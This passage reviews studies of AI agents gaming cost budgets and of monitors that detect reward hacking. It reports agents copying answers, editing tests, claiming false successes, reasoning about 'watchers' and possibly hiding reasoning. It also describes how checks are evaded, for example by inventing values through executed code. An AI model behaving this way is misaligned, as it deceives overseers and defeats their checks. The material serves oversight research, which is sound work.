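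In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the price of web searches instead. They gave models a notional 10,000 dollars to answer 500 questions and charged between nothing and the full 10,000 for each search. At 50 dollars a search, for example, a model could afford 200. Before each question, the instructions gave the price and the number of searches used and remaining, but the software didn't stop a model from overspending.

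Most models searched less as the price of a search rose but still exceeded the budget. Qwen3-30B-A3B came closest to staying within it, while Google's Gemma3-27B and another Qwen model often went over even when a search cost more than 50 dollars. Models from Meta and Mistral responded only weakly to price. When the instructions omitted the number of searches remaining and the models had to work it out, none of them controlled how many searches it made.

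Overspending of this kind raises the recorded cost, so it isn't gaming a cost signal. A model that games a limit would keep its recorded cost under that limit while leaving out necessary work or charging it elsewhere. The experiment also used imaginary money and had no penalty for overspending, so the models might behave differently under a limit that the software enforced.

A sweep multiplies the number of runs in an evaluation by the number of budgets, and researchers need several runs at each budget to tell a real change from chance.

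### Sharing one budget between problems

*R³-Bench* shows that a model can waste a budget even when it gains nothing by doing so. Wang, Ma and colleagues built 50 sets of six problems in each of three areas: mathematics, competitive programming and abstract reasoning. They measured how many tokens or actions each model used on a set without a budget, then allowed it 20% or 80% of that amount. The score was the number of problems solved, with no credit for unspent budget.

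For comparison, the researchers ran each model on every problem separately, five times at each of several budgets. From these results, they calculated how dividing the shared budget would have produced the highest number of correct answers. This division beat the model's actual score in 71 of 72 comparisons and tied in the other. The comparisons covered six models, three areas and two budgets, with and without tools.

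With tools and the tighter budget, GPT-5.5 solved an average of 1.80 of six abstract reasoning problems, compared with 4.92 for the calculated division of the budget. With the looser budget, the figures were 4.72 and 5.24. The calculation probably exaggerates what a model could achieve, because it selects budgets based on which runs had already succeeded. With only five runs at each budget, some of those successes will have been lucky.

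A simpler comparison avoids some of that hindsight by giving each problem one-sixth of the budget. With the looser budget and no tools, this equal split beat the choices of three or four of the six models (the paper gives both counts). With the tighter budget, an equal share could be too small to be useful. For example, GPT-5.5 would have had six tokens for each abstract reasoning problem.

The mistakes suggest poor budgeting. In the version without tools, models were less accurate on the last problem than on the first, even though the order was random. Under the tighter budget, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of the tokens attributable to a specific problem, compared with an equal share of 16.7%. In the version with tools, the most common reason that four of the six models missed a solvable problem under the tighter budget was that they had used their actions on other problems.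 Under the looser budget, the most common reason for four models was that they stopped after making some progress.

The actions left over when the model stopped early had no value, so keeping them improved neither its score nor its cost figure. An observer who saw only the unspent budget might still mistake this for hoarding.

The researchers also tried a rule that made the agent attempt every problem once before returning to any. With the tighter budget, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 out of six and improved the programming scores of the other two models tested. The rule didn't change the reward, so the earlier losses in programming came at least partly from how the agents divided their effort. But on abstract reasoning, the score of Tencent's Hy-3 fell from 1.22 to 0.48.

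### Removing or replacing an action

A budget sweep shows how the whole run changes, but not which actions were worthwhile. *To Call or Not to Call* values a tool call by answering the same question with and without the tool:

value of the call = score with the tool − score without it

Wu, Lee and colleagues applied this to 500 requests to describe a person, product or other subject, scoring each answer for factual accuracy. Without searching the web, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave 350 answers of low or middling accuracy and 150 of high accuracy. Searching improved 154 of the first group and made 48 of the second worse. For example, when asked about "Sky Blue", the model scored 1 for describing the colour, but 0.58 after a search, when it described Coventry City Football Club.

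When GPT-OSS-120B could choose whether to search, it searched on 30% of requests and scored 0.72 on average. Searching only where it helped would have meant searching on 61% of requests and scoring 0.81, so the model searched too little. On multiplication, it used a calculator too often, for 61% of problems when only 10% benefited. The extra calls had little value, but there is no sign that the model was gaming a measure, since the calculator was free and the score didn't depend on the number of calls.

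Chance can affect these values. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with it and 0.94 when the researchers took the better result for each request. Its answers varied randomly between runs, so some of that gain may be due to chance. If two independent attempts were each right 85% of the time, at least one would be right about 98% of the time even if search made no difference. Repeating each condition several times and comparing the averages reduces this error.

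In a longer run, the researcher can go back to one step, change it and let the agent continue. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines the value of the original action at that step as the usefulness of the original run minus that of the changed run. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, removes one of the ten documents in a search result, keeps everything before that point identical and runs the agent forward. Testing every document this way in a run with five searches takes 50 repeat runs.

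Removing one of an agent's actions can also change its later actions. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had originally chosen. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on quite different pages. The difference in the final result therefore includes the effects of every later choice that the removal affected.

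*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) makes a related argument against removal: a missing step can put the agent in a situation it would never normally meet. The paper recommends letting the agent choose that step again instead. This is more natural but measures something different. If the agent nearly always chooses the same useless search, choosing again will rarely show what would happen without it.

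Random variation also means these tests need a lot of computation. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) repeats the rest of the run several times after each change, because every later decision may differ each time. With ten repeats for each step of a 30-step run, the test takes about as much computation as 155 full runs. Even then, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so the test can detect only large effects.

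Two actions can also hide each other's value. If two searches both find the same recall notice, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both loses the notice. *Causal Agent Replay* handles this with Shapley values, which average an action's contribution over the orders in which the actions could be added, so each search would get half the credit. An exact calculation for 20 actions would involve more than a million combinations, so the method uses a sample.

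*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that deleting an agent from a team changes what every later agent receives, so the result doesn't show the value of any single message. Replacing one message and keeping the earlier history fixed gives a narrower comparison.

A researcher can test for skipped work by adding the missing action to a run and checking whether the result improves. *CausalFlow* (2026) does something similar with failed runs, replacing individual steps and checking whether the agent then succeeds. But gaming often produces runs that appear to succeed, so a test for it should start with low-cost runs that passed the usual check. If adding a missing search improves the result's quality, as measured by an independent check, but doesn't raise the agent's reward, the agent has an incentive to skip the search.

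Removal tests can undervalue precautions. Removing a software test that finds no fault doesn't change the result of that run, but the software test may prevent a serious failure in one run out of twenty. The operator needs to average results over many runs, including some that contain faults, before treating the software test as padding.

### How much can several checks catch?

An operator can combine methods, for example by checking the ledger, testing the answer and asking a person to review a random sample. Su derives a limit on how many false claims of success can still benefit the agent.

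Suppose check number k catches a false claim with probability sₖ, so it misses one with probability 1 − sₖ. A false claim pays off only if every check misses it. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the probability of that is the product of their miss rates:

m = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_K)

If a share f of all claims are false and the checks miss a share m of those, the share of all claims that are both false and undetected is f × m. Since f can't exceed 1, this share is at most m. Three independent checks that each catch half of all false claims together miss 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of them, so at most 12.5% of all claims are both false and undetected.

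The result depends heavily on whether the checks are independent. If all three miss the same claims, the limit is 50%, no better than with one check. If two miss the same claims and the third is independent, the limit is 25%. Checks that rely on the same tool log are likely to miss the same claims, because a false entry would cause errors in all of them.

The limit also applies to all the claims the agent submits, not to those the operator accepts. If 80 of 100 claims are false and the checks miss 12.5% of the false ones, the operator accepts ten false claims along with the 20 true ones, so a third of the accepted claims are false. Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that are false. The formula doesn't limit that share if detected false claims still count as claims.

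Catching false claims doesn't necessarily deter them either. Su assumes that the penalty for a detected claim at least cancels the gain from it. If the agent only loses the payment it would have received, it still profits on average from making false claims, because one in eight gets past three independent checks. An additional penalty removes the expected profit only if it is at least m/(1 − m) times the gain, where m is the probability that a false claim goes undetected. That is one-seventh of the gain with three independent checks and the whole gain with three fully correlated ones.

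The formula also treats detection rates as fixed. An agent that learns from experience may start making the false claims that its checks usually miss, which would raise the miss rates. Su recommends random audits so that the agent can't predict them, and acknowledges that independence fails if the agent can influence which check it faces.

Su reports that gaming fell from 0.333 to 0.115, but this was in a simulation, not in tests of language models. The simulation compares a fixed agent with one that has several controls, including audits, adjustable permissions and a choice of stronger models for harder tasks. A formula makes the simulated agent attempt fewer false claims as verification increases, so the result can't show whether a real agent would do the same.

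Verification also explains little of the fall. When Su removed it and kept the other controls, the rate rose only from 0.115 to 0.137. The rate seems to have fallen mainly because the agent failed less often and so had fewer failures to misreport. The reported rates match false claims as a share of all tasks, so dividing them by the failure rates gives the share of failures that the agent misreported. That share was about 73% for the fixed agent, 61% with the full set of controls and 72% without verification.

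Checks also use resources that could go to other work. In the simulation, removing verification raised the value produced per unit of resources by 14.0%, but lowered the net value by 8.7% once payments for false claims counted as a cost.

Su also ran two real models on 60 short tasks under four conditions. The rate of false success claims ranged from zero to 1.7%, or one task in 60. A program checked every answer, and the models had little control over how they reported their work, so the results don't show how well several checks would work against an agent that had learned to game them.

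## How well do monitors that read transcripts detect gaming?

Researchers have tested most monitors on general reward hacking, such as code written only to pass visible tests, and not on the gaming of cost signals. The monitors' error rates are therefore indirect evidence of how well they would detect cost gaming.

Some monitors read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both, while others read only the finished work. A monitor may be a set of fixed rules or a language model, often called a judge. To measure its accuracy, people hand-label some of the runs it has checked and count false alarms, where it flags an honest run, and misses, where it fails to flag gaming. They usually review most of the flagged runs but few of the others, so false alarm figures tend to be more reliable than miss figures.

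### Judging the finished work

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on 154 hard programming problems. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, a file for its solution, some test cases and the script that ran them, so it could copy the expected answers into its program or edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests (up to ten per problem), checked for changes to the test files, and gave a model judge the problem and the finished program. They then reviewed 27 suspicious submissions by hand.

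Across three commercial agents, 14 submissions passed every visible test but failed a hidden one. Seven were reward hacking, and three were heuristics, meaning programs that handle some inputs properly and guess the rest. The other four were honest attempts, including three with a correct but slow method. The hidden tests also missed some cases. Three heuristic programs passed every hidden test, and some programs with copied answers looked like ordinary failures because they failed even the visible tests.

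The check for edited files found six cases, all involving Google's Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after passing the tests, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had removed a time limit from the script, although its program was correct and would have passed anyway.

The model judge was more accurate. GPT-5 reviewed 290 submissions from OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code to problems with sound tests, and it raised one false alarm and missed no confirmed reward hacking. However, the paper's breakdown implies that only four of those submissions contained reward hacking. A judge that missed half of all cases would catch all four about 6% of the time.

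Nine other problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the instructions. On these, GPT-5 missed two hacks and raised two false alarms. It had no access to the tests, so a program that deliberately matched a faulty test looked like an honest mistake.

The heuristic programs are the closest parallel to skipping work to save resources. One of Claude Code's programs tried every possibility for small inputs and printed 0 for larger ones, with a comment that a full search would be infeasible. Gabor and colleagues call such programs misaligned but not reward hacking. They report that 20.7% of Claude Code's submissions to problems with sound tests were heuristic programs. Most of these can't have been among the 27 they reviewed, so the figure depends mainly on the judge's labels.

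### Following the actions

The Reward Hacking Benchmark detects exploits with fixed rules instead of a model judge. The rules search a log of the agent's commands and file changes. Reading any file in the grader's metadata folder, for example, counts as an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, in which the agent had listed a folder's contents but not used them.

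The 6% that Thaman calls a false-positive rate is the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of honest runs that were flagged. The rules flagged 6.5% of runs in the standard environment, so if the sample is representative, they wrongly flag only about 0.4% of honest runs.

A check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits. But with a sample that small, up to 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which would nearly double the measured rate. The rules can catch exploits that the agent never explains, which matters because 28% of the exploits had no stated rationale. But they can only find kinds of exploit that someone has anticipated.

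In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use the log to trace where an answer came from. They audited five agents on 108 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks. Their gaming check looks for each correct value in the output of the agent's commands and in the material the agent read. If the agent seems to have typed the value without calculating or reading it, GPT-5.5 reviews the evidence three times, and the run counts as gamed if GPT-5.5 reaches that verdict at least twice.

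The check labelled 10.3% of Claude Opus 5's runs as gamed and 50.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Depending on the agent, 78% to 100% of these verdicts relied on the model judge. The researchers reviewed all 63 verdicts of gaming for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol and agreed with every one.

Researchers tested the check for misses by inserting correct answers into runs it had cleared. The check flagged 36 of 38 runs where the inserted value had no source, but only 2 of 45 where executed code wrote the value. An agent could therefore usually avoid detection by putting an invented number in a script and running it.

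This check comes close to detecting skipped work, but the study didn't vary a cost signal, and "gamed" means only that the calculation left no trace. An agent that did a sum in its reasoning to save a tool call could leave the same gap, and the judge would then have to decide whether the task allowed the agent to skip the tool.

Sediqin and colleagues also test whether the agent claimed success on a failed run. In earlier work they cite, model judges trusted confident language too much, and none scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. Sediqin and colleagues instead find the claim with a simple text search, then rerun the benchmark's grader to check whether it is true. On 50 final messages from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text search scored 0.91 out of 1 against human labels, on a measure that counts both false alarms and misses. In a budget sweep, this method could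 show when an agent presents incomplete work as finished.

### Comparing early and late training

Some gaming is visible only as a change over time. A length penalty may shorten reasoning over hundreds of training steps while each short answer looks reasonable on its own.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether monitors can find when such a change begins. In rubric-based training, a model judge scores each answer against a list of criteria, and the score becomes the reward. The researchers gave the judge a known flaw:

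reward = clean score + 0.5 if the answer contains the shortcut

The shortcut was a particular word or phrase, a friendly closing remark, a fixed format, or praise for the answer. Several of these are padding. A small Qwen model learned to exploit the flaw in six of eight training runs.

The researchers dated the start of hacking with a formula that combines the gap between the reward and the clean score with the share of high-scoring answers that contain the shortcut. Five of the paper's authors also labelled 120 answers without seeing the training step, and pairs of them agreed on 85% of the answers on average. This shows that people can recognise the shortcuts consistently, but it doesn't confirm the start dates.

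The table compares four monitors. The average error covers only the runs in which the monitor detected hacking, and the token and cost figures are averages over four of the six runs.

| Monitor | Runs detected | Average error in training steps | Tokens used | Cost per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised detection agent | 6 of 6 | 20 | 1.67 million | $0.046 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 | 1.28 million | $1.56 |
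| Fixed monitor reading reasoning and answers | 3 of 6 | 72 | 0.10 million | $0.003 |
| The same fixed monitor, also shown the scores | 3 of 6 | 100 | 0.10 million | $0.003 |

The fixed monitors read three examples from each of 16 evenly spaced training steps and judged each step separately. The detection agent used the same model, but it could choose which steps to read, count phrases with code and compare early answers with late ones. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison can't measure how often the monitors would flag an honest run.

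How well the detection agent works also depends on its own search budget. When Wang and colleagues allowed it only a few tool calls, it often dated the start of hacking to near the end of training, when the shortcut had become obvious. In one run, it usually raised no alert when given the smallest budget. A larger budget generally helped, but not always, because the agent could still mistake other changes in style for the shortcut.

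Detection also depends on how the agent uses its budget. In an early trial with a different model, the agent mainly compared the first and last steps and dated the hacking to step 631 instead of step 116. An operator looking for the effects of a length penalty could make the same mistake by reading only the final model's answers.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1% of an operator's 10,000 runs are gamed, and a monitor flags 90% of the gamed runs and 5% of the honest ones. It then flags 90 gamed runs and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags are correct.

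The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common gaming is. The table shows this for the same monitor on 10,000 runs at three rates of gaming. The lowest is the exploit rate that Thaman measured with extra protections in the test environment, and the highest is the rate without them.

| Share of runs gamed | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
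|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 72 | 496 | 13% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 6.5% | 585 | 468 | 56% |

These error rates are realistic for agent tasks. Gabor and colleagues cite a METR evaluation in which 18 of GPT-5's 789 runs contained reward hacking, with a 4.6% false-alarm rate and a 16.7% miss rate. Those rates would give about 15 correct flags and 35 false ones.

Agents may also game hard tasks more often than the easy tasks a monitor was tested on. Thaman made the benchmark's tasks harder by adding data and hidden checks and by tightening time and memory budgets. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from zero to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thaman made these changes together, so the increase can't be attributed to the tighter budgets.

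Misses are hard to find by reading unflagged runs. In the example with 1% gaming, ten of the 9,415 unflagged runs are gamed, so a reviewer who read 50 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any. An operator can learn more about misses by planting known cases of gaming, as Sediqin and colleagues did with their inserted answers.

An operator who reviews every flag may accept 495 false alarms to find 90 gamed runs. If every flagged run were penalised automatically, more than five honest runs would be penalised for each gamed one. If many of the false alarms are runs that were honestly thrifty, the penalties would also discourage the savings that the cost signal was meant to produce.

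### Replaying real conversations

A developer can also look for gaming before releasing a model. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next response, and a grading model labels any known kinds of misbehaviour in it. A separate automated audit looks for new kinds. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to real traffic and compare the results with what the simulation predicted.

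Williams and colleagues studied about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For types of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. For types of forbidden content, they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses deliberately difficult prompts. The simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the usual test in seven.

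The simulation was less good at estimating exact rates. For GPT-5.4, its estimates were more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same for only 11 of 20 types of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Its forecast for calculator hacking was far too low, although the automated audit would have found that behaviour before GPT-5.1's release. The researchers ran that audit retrospectively, so they already knew what it should find.

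The forecasts also don't measure the grader's accuracy. The same grader labels the simulated and the real responses, so if it consistently misses one kind of gaming, the forecast and the measured rate can still agree. And a simulation of one million conversations is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in ten million.

One advantage of replaying conversations is that the unreleased model is less likely to recognise them as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations, 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% of ordinary tests as evaluations.

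Replaying an agent's work is harder because its tools depend on files and services that may have changed. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 internal coding conversations, another model imitated the tools' replies. It could consult the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, past tool replies and read-only network services. A judge asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the simulating model lacked that information, the judge chose the simulated run only 11.6% of the time.

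The ChatGPT experiments regenerate a single response, so they wouldn't show an agent hoarding budget over a long task. To test for cost gaming, a simulation would also need to reproduce prices, balances and charges.

### What a transcript can't settle

Thrift and gaming can look the same in a transcript. In the EvilGenie study, GPT-5 labelled a correct program as a heuristic when a code comment described one of the program's settings as optimised for performance. Storing answers that a program often needs is a normal way to save time, but it can look like copying the expected answers. A transcript may show that the battery research agent skipped a search, but not whether it would have done so regardless of the search's price.

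A length penalty can also remove the text that a monitor would read. After RecGPT-Mobile's shopping model stopped reasoning, for example, a monitor of its reasoning would have had almost nothing to read.

There is limited evidence on how much graders gain from reading a model's reasoning. Williams and colleagues estimated misbehaviour rates from public conversations with and without the model's reasoning. The estimates were wrong by an average factor of 2.5 with the reasoning and 3.1 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. These averages cover many kinds of misbehaviour, and reasoning may matter more for some than others. The researchers also warn that future models may write reasoning that is harder to follow, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions.

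Models sometimes reason about how someone will grade or monitor them, which OpenAI calls metagaming in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). In one test, a model that had been told not to write code considered running some anyway, then reasoned that whoever was monitoring the conversation would see it. In another, it considered whether hidden tests would catch its workaround for the requirements. A model that behaves well only because it expects someone to check may behave differently when it doesn't expect a check.

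Metagaming became more common while OpenAI trained o3 to improve its capabilities. In alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the trend, since metagaming also increased in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. The model also used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for the people or systems that might be checking its work. Researchers found these terms only after extensive manual reading, and a monitor searching for obvious words such as "reward" would miss them.

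A drop in reasoning about oversight can be hard to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of responses late in this training to 2.7% in the released model, while misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for better reasons or had learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight. Training a model to avoid reasoning that a monitor flags could make the problem worse, because the model might learn to hide the reasoning instead of changing its behaviour.

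Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Manual review, which counted only metagaming that the models put in writing, confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal coding conversations and 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT responses.

Monitoring also uses up some of the savings from a cost signal. If a length penalty cuts the cost of a run from 30 cents to 20 and a judge costs 5 cents per run, the net saving is 5 cents instead of 10. Reading a random tenth of runs would reduce the average monitoring cost to half a cent per run, but the monitor would then miss most individual cases of gaming.

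### Combining monitors

Because each method has different weaknesses, an operator can combine several, running a cheap check first and then having a more expensive judge or a person read the runs it selects. Gabor and colleagues suggest using hidden tests as the first check to reduce calls to a judge. However, in their study hidden tests added little to what the judge found. Also, if the first check clears a gamed run, that run never reaches the later checks.

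Suppose two independent monitors each have the error rates from the earlier example, and 100 of 10,000 runs are gamed. The operator could act when either monitor flags a run, or only when both do.

| Rule | Gamed runs flagged | Honest runs flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Either of two monitors | 99 | 965 | 9% |
| Both monitors | 81 | 25 | 77% |

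Requiring both flags removes most false alarms but misses nine more gamed runs. Accepting either flag catches nearly all the gaming but produces almost twice as many false alarms. An operator might penalise only the runs with both flags and read every run with at least one.

These figures and the limit Su derives on undetected false claims both assume that the monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two language models reading the same transcript may well make the same mistake. In the EvilGenie study, many of the judges missed the same reward hack because none of them could see the faulty test behind it. Showing a judge the test would have helped more than replacing it with another judge.

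Checks that use different evidence are more likely to complement each other. Sediqin and colleagues combined their gaming and false-claim checks with two that rely less on a judge: rerunning the benchmark's grader and repeating the task five times. Only 19 of 84 recorded passes cleared all four. Rerunning the grader and repeating the task rejected 50, and the gaming and false-claim checks rejected 15 more. Between a third and a half of the flagged tasks failed only one check, so removing any check would have let some through. But many of these rejections reflect unreliable results or grading errors rather than gaming.

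To detect gaming of cost signals, an operator could combine a judge with a ledger and a budget sweep. An agent that invents a recall notice to save money might fool the judge and leave the ledger correct, but a person could still catch it by checking the notice against the official register.
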